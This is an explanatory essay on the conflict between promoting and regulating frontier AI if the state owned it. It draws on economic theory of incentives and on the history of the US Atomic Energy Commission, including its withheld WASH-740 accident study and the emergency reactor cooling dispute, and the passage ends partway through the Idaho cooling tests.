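# Conflicts between promoting and regulating when the state owns frontier AI

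## Why a state that owns a technology may regulate it badly, or well

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, while governments buy them, test them and write laws about them. As the systems have become more useful to armies and spies, and more dangerous if misused, some politicians and researchers have proposed that the state should own the companies or build the most advanced systems itself. Nationalization, the transfer of a company or industry from private to state ownership, would make the same government responsible for building the technology and judging whether it is safe enough to use.

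Governments have promoted and regulated the same technology before. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), created by a 1946 law, built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and set safety rules for both. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012), a dissertation on regulators that also have other duties, recounts how critics charged for years that the AEC's safety programmes were too weak to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress passed a law abolishing the AEC and giving its regulatory work to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Whether a state that owned frontier AI would face the same problem depends partly on what kind of control it took.

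### Forms of state control

Under full ownership, the state owns the laboratory and its AI systems and employs its staff. A state monopoly exists when the law allows only the state to develop or own a technology. A government could own one laboratory without having a monopoly, leaving private rivals in business. That would matter for safety because outsiders could compare the state laboratory with its rivals, and a regulator could close the state laboratory without ending work on the technology.

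Under part-ownership, the state holds shares alongside private investors, as several 2026 proposals would have it do with AI companies. The state then gains when the company's value rises, whether or not its shares give it any say over safety.

Soft nationalization is growing state control over private AI companies through rules, contracts and access demands, without a transfer of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes how this control is likely to escalate in the United States. The government first monitors the companies through required reports and tests. Companies then need its permission for some training and releases. Later it draws them into classified work and decides who gets scarce computing hardware. The essay treats soft nationalization as already under way and outright seizure as an option for a crisis. Not everyone uses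 the term this way. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes every version, applies "soft" to the government holding shares, which is partial ownership.

### Who owns it and who can stop it

None of these forms determines who checks the work. An agency has a dual mandate when the law tells it both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety. Self-regulation goes further, because the organisation that does the work also sets and enforces its own safety rules. A separate regulator is a safety authority outside the body that builds, runs or promotes the technology, with the power to stop that body's work. Either kind of owner may have a separate regulator or not, which gives four combinations.

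| | Separate regulator | Dual mandate or self-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Private owner** | US power reactors under the NRC | US power reactors under the AEC |
| **State owner** | French power reactors | AEC weapons plants, US Navy reactors, NASA spacecraft and, in practice, Soviet power reactors |

People who cite the AEC as a warning against state ownership often confuse the effects of ownership with those of a dual mandate to promote and regulate. Private utilities owned many of the power reactors that the AEC licensed, so weak regulation of those reactors is evidence about dual mandates but little evidence about ownership. The same is true of two later cases in Carrigan. The Minerals Management Service leased out American offshore oil fields, collected the revenue and policed the drilling until the Gulf of Mexico spill of 2010. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry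 that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. Companies owned the rig and the reactors. Both governments responded by separating the regulator from the promoter, which required no change in ownership.

A regulator can also come to favour an industry that it neither owns nor has been told to promote. The R Street Institute quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. If Kahn was right, this bias begins when officials have to answer for the industry's output, and state ownership makes that responsibility about as great as it can be.

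### How ownership may weaken oversight

**Visible output crowds out unseen safety work.** The standard account is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economic theory paper about workers with several tasks. Its running example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or the ability to think, so a bonus for scores leads the teacher to put less effort into everything else.

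In the simplest version of the model, a worker splits effort between two tasks, *t₁* and *t₂*, and tires according to the total. The employer pays *α₁* for each unit of measured success on one task and *α₂* on the other. A worker who does some of both must find them equally rewarding at the margin, so *α₁* = *α₂*. If nobody can measure the second task, *α₂* is zero, and any positive *α₁* pulls all the effort into the first. An employer who needs both tasks done therefore does best to set *α₁* to zero as well and pay a flat salary. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it as they are asked.)

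Safety is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one laboratory runs a 1 percent chance of disaster each year and another runs half that. Over ten years the riskier one has a 90 percent chance of a clean record and the safer one 95 percent, so an outsider can hardly tell them apart by their records. A new system, by contrast, is easy for ministers to see. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the argument to federal agencies. It claims that agencies regularly fall short on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, because success on them brings few rewards. *When Goals Collide* (Government Executive, 2008) reported this claim before the article came out.

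Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer a remedy. The employer should group tasks by how easy they are to measure, assign the measurable ones to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, and give strong incentives only to the first. This supports creating a separate safety body even if honesty and independence are not a concern. But they acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated. A factory worker can always work faster by taking less care, so speed and care can't be assigned to different people. Similarly, a safety body can take over the testing of a finished AI system, but much of the care that goes into building one has to come from the builders.

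**The owner controls the evidence.** A regulator needs test results, incident reports and people willing to explain them. Private companies also hide evidence, but the state or a court can compel them to hand it over. When the state is the owner, the officials seeking the evidence work for the same government as the officials hiding it, and that government may be able to classify it. Carrigan reports a milder version of this concern from a 2010 congressional hearing, where critics of the Federal Reserve argued that a central bank that also supervises banks could be tempted to prop up weak ones to hide its own mistakes. This was a suspicion about incentives, and Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve.

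A state that controls the evidence about a technology can hide excessive caution as well as laxity. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave neither evidence nor specifics. Anthropic could dispute the decision in public because it had its own knowledge of the model. If the government had owned the model, no outside party would have known enough to dispute the decision.

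Legislators who try to protect safety by funding it run into the same difficulty. *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) gives the example of California's transport department in the 1990s. The legislature tried, with limited success, to impose an accounting system that would show whether the department spent money as instructed, and a consultancy could find no consistent measure of what the department produced.

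**One agency can rarely punish another.** James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal raised this problem in a 1977 essay, *Can the government regulate itself?* They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," and thought that people who wanted more regulation might do well to leave day-to-day management in private hands.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) turned the idea into a theory of two decisions: whether the regulated body obeys a rule, and whether the regulator punishes a violation. A regulated body obeys when obeying would hurt it less than the violation is likely to. Obeying tends to be harder for a public agency than for a company, because a company can often pass the expense on to customers, while the agency has to ask politicians for the money. Violating the rule tends to hurt the agency less,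 because it has no market share to lose and is more likely to escape the penalty. The regulator punishes when punishing would cause it less trouble than ignoring the violation. A fine on a public agency falls on the public whom the regulator serves, and closure is seldom a serious threat; in Konisky and Teodoro's example, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

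Konisky and Teodoro's clearest case is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. It resisted two environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam, lost a series of administrative and court decisions, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. One case cannot establish a general pattern, and Konisky and Teodoro concede that earlier research consisted almost entirely of case studies. But their theory predicts that a regulator will punish government agencies less than private firms even when it knows about every violation, so secrecy cannot explain the predicted leniency.

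### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these pressures interact. A state AI agency has 100 units of effort to spend in a year. A unit spent on development earns it 2 points of credit with the politicians who fund it. A unit spent on safety cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.0001. An accident would cost society 100,000 points, but the agency would feel only 5,000 of them, in lost budget and reputation. A unit of safety work is then worth

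- to the agency: 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.5 points
- to society: 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 points

The agency compares 0.5 with 2 and puts all its effort into development, even if nobody there is reckless or dishonest. If society also values a unit of development at 2 points, it would want the agency to do the opposite. Someone who thinks a unit of AI development is worth more than 10 points to society would see nothing wrong with the agency's choice. A good part of the public quarrel over AI is about how much development is worth to society and has little to do with who owns the laboratories.

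If secrecy lets the agency conceal half of its accidents, its expected loss from an accident falls from 5,000 points to 2,500, and a unit of safety work is worth 0.25 points. The 2 points for development do not change, because the agency can still announce its successes.

Liability raises the agency's own loss from an accident above 5,000 points. Once that loss exceeds 20,000 points, a fifth of society's loss, a unit of safety is worth more than 2 points to the agency and it changes its decision. Courts can impose such losses on a company, up to the point of bankruptcy. Under sovereign immunity, they can do this to a government only if it consents, and if the treasury pays the damages, the agency's own loss may hardly change.

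A separate regulator can refuse to let a system run until the safety work is done, which reduces the value of development from 2 to zero in the meantime. To see how much safety work the regulator should require, suppose the first 40 units each cut the risk by 0.0001 and every later unit cuts it by only 0.00001.

| Units spent on safety | Cut in yearly accident risk | Points to the agency | Points to society |
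|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 | 0.0040 | 140 | 520 |
| 100 | 0.0046 | 23 | 460 |

Left alone, the agency spends nothing on safety. If a regulator insists on 40 units, the agency complies, because 140 points are better than none. But this works only if the agency expects the order to stand. An agency that hopes the president or the legislature will overturn the order is comparing a certain 140 points with a chance of 200, and it will fight whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 70 percent. After Tellico, the Tennessee Valley Authority might have thought its chances were quite high.

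A regulator can also demand too much safety. Officials who are blamed for accidents but get no credit for useful technology care only about accidents, so they will demand 100 units. The last 60 units add safety worth 60 points to society but use up development worth 120, leaving society 60 points worse off at the end of the year. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem in private business, where a worker who owns a machine may use it too cautiously and spend too much effort maintaining it. Their remedy is better pay for output. The equivalent for a regulator would be a duty to weigh what the public loses from delay. This remedy is awkward because the duty, if it grows, becomes a dual mandate again.

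### The case for state ownership as a safety measure

Private companies face the same choice with different numbers. Suppose that profit and the fear of being overtaken make a unit of development worth 6 points to a company, and that it would lose 30,000 points in an accident before it went bankrupt. A unit of safety is then worth 3 points, so the company too spends everything on development. People who favour state ownership on safety grounds want to reduce the developer's gain from each unit of development. A state laboratory has no shareholders, and if it holds a monopoly, it has no domestic competitor to beat to market. If a unit of development earned the agency less than half a point, it would choose safety work even though it would lose only 5,000 points in an accident.

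The theory of multiple tasks, usually cited as a warning about bureaucracy, also supports the case for state ownership. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that fixed salaries suit work with important results that nobody can measure. Civil servants are more likely to be paid this way than engineers who hold shares in a company racing towards its next release. On this reasoning, a public laboratory could be a better place for careful work, provided that politicians do not create similar pressure by setting launch dates or promising to stay ahead of China. That condition is hard to meet, because a national monopoly ends the race between companies within one country but not the race between countries, and may raise the prestige at stake in it.

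Competition can also discourage companies from breaking rules, a point that advocates of state ownership tend to leave out. Konisky and Teodoro cite findings that companies caught breaking rules can lose more in share value and business than they pay in fines. A monopoly agency doesn't risk losing business this way because its customers can't go elsewhere.

The other strong argument is that an owner has the authority to order its own laboratory to stop, without a licensing hearing and without first proving its case to a court. Under soft nationalization, where the laboratory is still privately owned, it is less clear who has that authority. In the Fable 5 dispute, as The Cairo Review describes it, a cloud provider, the developer, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision among themselves, and it remained unclear who had the right to make it. Full state ownership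 would settle that question at once, but the minister who could halt the project might not use that power, because the same minister would have to explain the delay. The R Street Institute doubts that state ownership would even make authority clear, and quotes OECD reports in which political interference in state-owned firms leads to "unclear lines of responsibility".

Rowthorn and Chang argue in *The Political Economy of Privatisation* that a large public enterprise may be just as efficient as a private one, as long as the government has the will and the power to make it so. Their argument applies fairly well to safety. Ownership gives the government the power to make the enterprise safe, but the will has to come from elsewhere. A separate regulator is one way to supply it when the government is focused on output.

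### When one agency should do both jobs

Theory sometimes favours combining tasks in one agency. In Ting's model, a legislature wants two tasks done and cannot see how hard an agency works at either. It can give both to one agency or split them between two. If the agency cares less than the legislature about both tasks, the legislature should combine them, because a single reward for succeeding at both gets more out of the agency than two separate rewards would. If the agency cares at least as much as the legislature about one task, separation is better, because a combined agency would take money from the other task. Ting's example is the US Air Force, which prefers striking distant targets to supporting troops at the front, and would probably neglect the troops if it had sole charge of both.

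An agency set up to win a technological race is much like the Air Force in this respect, so Ting's model suggests removing its responsibility for safety. But Ting deliberately left out any benefit from combining the two jobs, which Carrigan took into account. Across a broad set of US federal agencies, Carrigan found that regulators with other duties do perform worse on average, as measured by ratings of how well programmes met their goals rather than by accident records. He also found that combining the jobs can still work better than dividing them when the work needs close coordination. Defenders of the Federal Reserve made this argument in 2010, saying that supervising banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy and to lend in a crisis.

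His later articles refine both parts of the finding. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) attributes the poor results largely to agencies that must treat the same targets in conflicting ways, such as by helping an industry while policing it. In the formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), coordination matters most when confusion about priorities does the most damage, so the agencies with the best reasons to split may also lose the most by splitting. Keeping the jobs together has attracted some interest in AI policy. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) looks for lessons in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and controls nuclear technology.

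A state AI laboratory would probably meet both of Carrigan's conditions. Its safety staff would have to hold back systems that their colleagues were trying to finish, and would need those colleagues' knowledge of how the systems work. The laboratory could compromise by separating the two groups internally, but Carrigan warns that such separation makes it harder to get the benefits of close contact. A separate regulator could keep some of those benefits if the law placed its inspectors permanently inside the laboratory, gave them full access to the laboratory's records, and ensured that the laboratory's director did not employ them.

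## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator of private reactors, 1954–1971

Congress first made nuclear technology a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the AEC to own all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) and the plants that made parts for bombs. The AEC's main job was to build weapons. It could look into civilian uses, but Mazuzan and Walker (1984) recount in *Controlling the Atom* that the agency put off major civilian work until the weapons programme was on a sound footing. They also note that some of the strongest supporters of this monopoly were conservative politicians who had spent their careers fighting government encroachment on business.

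A second Atomic Energy Act gave the AEC its dual mandate in 1954. By then a presidential commission had warned that fossil fuels might run short as early as 1975, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would win prestige by getting ahead in nuclear power. The new law let private companies build and own reactors. It required the AEC "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of how the AEC regulated reactors in the 1960s, describes the aim as rules that would protect the public without discouraging private investment.

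To attract companies, the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise their own research, and lend them government-owned fuel for seven years without the usual charge. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six power reactors itself. The AEC, which wanted private industry to lead, opposed the bill, and the House narrowly defeated it. The threat of state ownership gave the AEC another reason to want private reactors built quickly, because it now had to show that private industry could build them.

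### The commissioners, the regulators and their overseers

Five commissioners ran the AEC. The president appointed them for five-year terms, and they made decisions by majority vote. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who chaired the commission from 1961 to 1971, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. The agency had roughly 7,000 employees throughout the 1960s. Its regulatory staff grew from 339 in 1964 to 540 in 1971.

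Harold Price, a lawyer, led that staff until 1971. In 1961 the commissioners moved him out from under the general manager, who ran the rest of the agency, so that he reported directly to them. Two years later his staff moved to a building eighteen miles from headquarters because office space was short. These changes gave the AEC some of the internal separation that Carrigan discusses, but they also isolated the regulators. According to Walker, the offices that built weapons and developed reactors regarded regulation as a backwater and saw an advantage in keeping the regulators isolated, few and overworked.

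The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave a second opinion. Its fifteen part-time members came mostly from universities and research laboratories, and nobody employed in the nuclear industry could join. The members also favoured nuclear power, but Walker judged that they had much less of an institutional stake in its rapid growth.

A company that wanted a reactor needed a permit to build it and later a licence to run it. For the permit, the regulatory staff examined the site and the preliminary design, and negotiated changes with the company. The advisory committee did its own review and sent a letter to the AEC's chairman. From 1962, a board of two technical experts and a specialist in hearings then took evidence in public. The commissioners could review the board's decision. The applicant had to give "reasonable assurance" that the reactor would pose no undue risk to the public.

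Murphy, a law professor who sat on the AEC's licensing boards, points out in *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards* (1968) that the AEC had never settled how much risk was tolerable. Murphy also reports that no company had ever continued with an application that the staff opposed. Companies changed their plans or withdrew, so an outsider could learn little about how strict the staff was from the number of formal refusals.

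Congress left oversight of the AEC to one body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. It handled every bill on atomic energy, and by the early 1960s it also authorised the AEC's entire budget. The AEC couldn't play one committee off against another, as most agencies can, and it rarely defied the Joint Committee. The committee wanted safe reactors, but it also wanted many of them soon, because its leaders believed that nuclear power would meet the rising demand for electricity without polluting the air. Holifield, one of those leaders, complained about AEC procedures that slowed the industry down. In 1962 the committee got its own staff director, James Ramey, appointed as an AEC commissioner. In 1968 Craig Hosmer, its senior Republican, received a standing ovation from an industry audience when he proposed, half in jest, that Congress abolish the advisory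 committee on safety.

AEC officials knew that the dual mandate damaged their credibility. Seaborg and Price remarked in 1970 that the AEC had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years". In 1968 the AEC's general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, told the commissioners that a separate agency would bring "maximum objectivity and impartiality" to safety reviews. He still advised against it, partly because it would make informal consultation harder and partly because an independent regulator might burden the AEC's development programmes. The loss of consultation is a real drawback, as Carrigan's work on coordination suggests, but a regulator's purpose is to impose such burdens.

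### Decisions that favoured growth

In 1956, the year of the Gore–Holifield bill, the AEC granted a permit to build the Fermi reactor near Detroit, even though the advisory committee, which was more cautious than the AEC's staff, had reported against it. Fermi was a fast breeder, an advanced type designed to make more fuel than it used. Trade unions sued, arguing that once a company had spent so much money, the AEC would never refuse it a licence to operate. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1961, holding that a permit to build did not guarantee a licence to operate. The AEC let the reactor run at very low power in 1963 and at much higher power in 1965. In October 1966 some of its fuel melted. The accident injured no member of the public, but the reactor was still out of action when Murphy wrote two years later.

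In 1957 Congress responded to the Fermi permit by establishing the advisory committee in law and requiring it to review every application and publish its advice. The AEC could no longer overrule the committee quietly. The permit was still contentious in 1967, when Hosmer challenged a critic, Elizabeth Hogan, at a hearing to name one instance in 21 years of the AEC neglecting public safety under pressure. She thought of Fermi only afterwards and wrote in to say so, and Conway (1967), the Joint Committee's staff director, passed her letter to Seaborg for comment. Fermi does show the AEC taking a risk that its outside advisers would not take. It is weaker evidence of why the AEC took that risk, although the AEC was under pressure the year it issued the permit to prove that private industry could build reactors.

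The motive is much clearer in a study of what a bad accident would do. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor disaster, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, under which the government would pay up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. Before the Act passed, the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, which universities ran for it, to estimate the damage from a worst-case accident. In its report, WASH-740, the laboratory estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. Its best guess was that the yearly chance of a major accident at any one reactor was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

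The Act's cover for new reactors would end in 1967, and in 1964 Holifield asked for an update of WASH-740. The original study had assumed a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, but reactors had grown, so the update assumed 1,000. The Brookhaven team would not assume that safety systems would work, because its task was to describe the worst accident that nobody could rule out. It found that such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion of damage. One estimate ran to 45,000 deaths, but the team left casualties out of its draft.

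AEC officials hoped these numbers would look less alarming if they could show that a catastrophe was unlikely. They hired a consultancy, the Planning Research Corporation, which looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The firm concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a catastrophe every five years on average. The record was too short to support a lower figure, even though it contained no catastrophes. If the true chance were one in 500, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The consultants believed the real chance was smaller, but this was a judgement.

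Any report would now cause problems for the AEC, because a frightening one would help the opponents of nuclear power and a reassuring one, which assumed that safety systems worked, would suggest that the industry no longer needed government insurance. Commissioner John Palfrey warned his colleagues that if they also allowed reactors in cities, they would appear to be calling the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish the report. The AEC showed the drafts to an industry committee, which urged it to keep the results from the public.

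In June 1965 Seaborg told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but gave no figures. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal to print nothing about the report. David Pesonen, a Californian campaigner against a proposed reactor, asked for a copy, and Palfrey, who had by then given way, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." Congress extended the insurance scheme for ten years.

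Walker concludes that the AEC's "commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulatory program." He adds that scientists and engineers lost little, because the update contained no vital new knowledge about reactor safety. The public lost more, because people living near a proposed 1,000-megawatt reactor had only the 1957 figures, which described a much smaller reactor.

Three later disputes are harder to judge. The first concerned the waste heat that power stations release into rivers, lakes and the sea, where it can harm fish. Nuclear plants of the time released more of it than coal plants did. The AEC declined to regulate this heat, arguing that it had legal authority only over radiation, and a federal appeals court upheld its position in January 1969. Walker attributes the AEC's reluctance to fear that the cost of cooling equipment would make nuclear power less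 competitive. A separate regulator would have worked under the same law, but it would have had less reason to accept this gap and could have asked Congress to fill it.

The next dispute began inside the AEC's own Livermore laboratory. In October 1969 two scientists there, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued that radiation from nuclear plants could cause 17,000 cancer deaths a year. They assumed that the whole population received the highest average dose that federal rules allowed, but actual plants released far less. The AEC rejected the estimate, though it could not prove that small doses were harmless. It also refused to let Minnesota set stricter limits for a plant there, and a federal court agreed in December 1970 that only the federal government could set them. In June 1971 the AEC moved some way towards its critics by proposing tighter design targets for radioactive releases, despite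 objections from the industry.

The AEC lost the third dispute outright. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC took until December to decide how it would comply, and its rules were narrow. A licensing board, for example, could ignore environmental effects that nobody at the hearing had raised. In July 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, rebuked the AEC and forced it to rewrite the rules. Walker attributes the narrow rules in large part to a wish to avoid delay, but having to rewrite them nearly halted licensing.

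### Decisions that went against the industry

The AEC never allowed a large reactor in the middle of a city, though companies asked to build them. In December 1962 Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, applied to build the largest power reactor in the world at Ravenswood, in Queens. By the AEC's sample calculation, a reactor of that size should be at least 21.5 miles from the nearest sizeable town, but some five million people lived or worked within five miles of Ravenswood. The company relied on extra safety equipment, and its chairman, Harland Forbes, argued that a plant was either safe to build or not, whether an accident would affect 500 people or 5,000,000. The regulatory staff answered that nobody could evacuate millions of people in time. Consolidated Edison withdrew its application in January 1964, after a year of local protest.

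When Boston's electricity company proposed a site nine miles from the city centre, the AEC's regulatory staff asked the commissioners for a formal ban on city reactors. The reactor development division objected that a ban would harm the public image of reactor safety, and the commissioners refused. The staff went on turning such sites down in private, and adopted an unwritten rule that no large reactor could have more people around it than Indian Point, a site 24 miles from New York. Companies could still build in populous suburbs, but not in cities. In this case, the wish to promote nuclear power kept the AEC from stating its policy openly but had less effect on the policy itself.

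Earthquake risk ended plans for reactors at two sites in California. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company wanted to build one at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, within about a quarter of a mile of the San Andreas fault zone. The AEC had few new reactor orders at the time, and in the spring of 1963 both its staff and the advisory committee gave preliminary approval. Later that year geologists found a smaller fault in the company's reactor pit. Experts from the US Geological Survey, which was not part of the AEC, thought an earthquake could move the ground there by up to three feet. The company offered to set the reactor on a bed of sand with three feet of clearance around it. In October 1964 the advisory committee accepted this design, but the regulatory staff rejected it because there was no way to test it, and the company abandoned the project within days.

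Murphy counts only two cases up to 1968 in which the staff and the advisory committee disagreed. The committee was more cautious about Fermi, and the staff was more cautious about Bodega Bay. So the committee, an outside body with no duty to promote nuclear power, was not always stricter than the staff.

The AEC's staff favoured a utility's application to build a reactor at Malibu, near Los Angeles. It asked the Geological Survey to describe the chance of ground movement there as "negligible" instead of "very low", and the Survey did. After 41 days of hearings, the licensing board ruled in July 1966 that the reactor's design must allow for such movement. The utility accepted the ruling, but the AEC's staff appealed. The commissioners upheld the board's ruling in March 1967, and the utility abandoned the project in 1970.

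Walker observes that by 1967 orders for reactors were booming, so the commissioners had little reason to fear the effect of one refusal. Organised opposition mattered too. At San Onofre, further down the coast, geologists described similar earthquake risks, but hardly anyone protested and the reactor got its permit easily.

The AEC also overruled the industry on technical questions that drew less public attention. In November 1965, the advisory committee warned that the pressure vessel, the thick steel container around a reactor's core, might burst, and that the building meant to hold in the radioactivity might then fail too. The regulatory staff imposed stricter requirements on vessels over the industry's protests. Walker lists other such decisions, including the AEC's emphasis on worst-case accidents when judging designs.

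### A two-sided verdict

Walker finds both the industry and its critics partly right. He writes that the AEC "did not operate in meek and heedless complicity" with the companies it regulated. But its duty to promote nuclear power inclined it to sympathise with their concerns, and it put promotion ahead of regulation. The NRC, the AEC's successor, employed Walker and sponsored his book, though he says it gave him full access and did not interfere. His chapter on the WASH-740 update is unflattering to the AEC.

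A regulator with the same staff, reactors and beliefs, but no duty to promote, probably would have published the WASH-740 update. The commissioners' main worry was the growth of the industry, and more staff would not have changed their decision to withhold the update. A sincere belief that reactors were safe may explain why officials thought the figures would mislead people, but not why Palfrey told Pesonen that there was no report. Walker finds the same concern for growth in the AEC's resistance to strict limits on radon, a radioactive gas, in uranium mines.

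Understaffing explains the delays better than it explains the secrecy. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' caseload grew by about 600 percent while their number grew by only about 50 percent, so each had more than four times as much work. Presidents Johnson and Nixon limited hiring across the government, and Seaborg appealed to Nixon in person for money to hire more regulators. A separate agency might have faced the same limits, but it would not have had to compete with reactor development for money within one agency's budget. Walker blames the AEC for refusing to fund safety research on ordinary power reactors, which led to a bitter dispute over emergency cooling.

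Larger reactors raised questions that had not come up with the small plants of 1962, such as what would happen if the core of a very large one melted. The AEC could have refused permits for reactors far larger than any in operation, so Walker is too lenient in holding that it had only limited authority over reactor size because companies decided what to order. In 1965 the advisory committee suggested a similar policy on permits for sites in cities. But the AEC's promoters had been hoping for orders for big reactors.

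Belief in nuclear power is the hardest cause to separate from the mandate. AEC officials thought nuclear power was safe and cleaner than coal, and the members of the advisory committee also supported it. A separate regulator that recruited from the same small group of experts and answered to the same Joint Committee would probably have licensed most of the same plants. But people with serious doubts about nuclear power were unlikely to join an agency devoted to it, so the mandate may have helped create the belief.

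The law also left the AEC's leaders some choice. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in August 1971, had the same dual mandate, but he decided against appealing the Calvert Cliffs ruling and removed Price. In October he told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight political battles for it and would act as "a referee serving the public interest."

Ownership explains little of this record. Only the Malibu applicant was publicly owned, by the city of Los Angeles, and the AEC stopped that project anyway. The federal government had a stake in private reactors. It owned all the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, it paid for research, and it would have paid most of the insured cost of a disaster. But when it refused a permit, the plant belonged to someone else. The 1954 Act exempted the AEC's weapons plants from licensing, and Price could only give advice on the safety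 of reactors that the AEC owned.

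## The dispute over emergency reactor cooling, 1970–1973

In late 1970, the AEC's own researchers reported problems with the emergency cooling systems on which large American power reactors depended. The agency's response is unusually well documented because critics obtained its internal memoranda and cross-examined its staff in public.

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes a typical reactor of the time. The core contained about a hundred tons of uranium, in ceramic pellets inside tens of thousands of thin metal rods. Water flowed between the rods and carried off the heat used to generate electricity. It kept the rods' metal skin, the cladding, at about 600°F, although the centres of the pellets reached about 4,000°F. If a large pipe broke, the water would escape. The chain reaction would stop, because it needs water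 to slow the neutrons, but the radioactive waste in the fuel would keep producing enough heat to melt the core. An emergency core cooling system is a back-up water supply that has to flood the core again within about a minute.

Without that water, the core would begin to melt within minutes. It would melt through the steel reactor vessel within an hour and through the building's concrete floor within about a day. Engineers called this the China syndrome because the molten fuel would sink into the ground, as if toward China. Explosions might also crack the building and release radioactive gases, which accounted for about a tenth of the core's radioactivity.

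The AEC had long relied on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, as the last barrier. By 1966 its experts had realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through it. A task force led by William Ergen, of the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, acknowledged this in a report in October 1967. According to Walker, the AEC's press release announcing the report did not indicate what it had found. From then on, protection against the worst accidents depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had yet tested in a working reactor.

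### Who controlled the safety research

The AEC's regulators had no research budget of their own. Milton Shaw, whose division developed new reactors, also ran the research on reactor safety. His main experiment was to be the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho in which engineers would break a coolant pipe on purpose. According to *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's own history, the researchers first expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. Shaw, who had trained in the Navy's reactor programme, stopped the work to impose much stricter quality standards. Suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps, and construction halted from May 1968 to October 1970.

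Researchers in Idaho saw no reason to build a short-lived test reactor in a desert to the standards used for submarine reactors. Shaw thought an experiment with unreliable parts would prove nothing, and he blamed the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, for the delays. The laboratory's history supports the researchers' view. Walker finds that Phillips did manage the project badly, and that the AEC had changed the purpose of the test in 1967, which required a redesign of the reactor.

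Money for safety research was also short, partly because Shaw wanted it for breeder reactors, the type used at Fermi. Primack and von Hippel cite articles in *Science* by the reporter Robert Gillette, who found that from 1965 to 1968 the AEC diverted or did not spend $12 million, or 8.5 percent, of the roughly $140 million that Congress had voted for reactor safety research. Gillette reported that some of the money for studying the safety of ordinary reactors went to developing the breeder. The safety budget also shifted towards breeders. By Walker's figures, yearly spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while companies were building dozens of these reactors.

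Shaw had support for these choices. The commissioners and the Joint Committee both wanted a breeder quickly. The government's budget office, looking for savings during the Vietnam War, asked why spending on safety research should grow when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe. The manufacturers thought their designs were safe enough and much of the research was unnecessary, so they were not pressing for the tests either. The AEC's regulators and its advisory committee wanted the results soonest, but neither controlled the money.

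### The Idaho tests

While LOFT was delayed, the Idaho researchers worked with a small model called Semiscale, which used an electric heater instead of nuclear fuel. In four tests in November and December 1970, they heated the model core, let the cooling water escape through a break in a pipe, and then injected emergency water. Computer programs had predicted that this water would cool the core, but steam pressure kept it out, and about 90 percent of it escaped through the same break.

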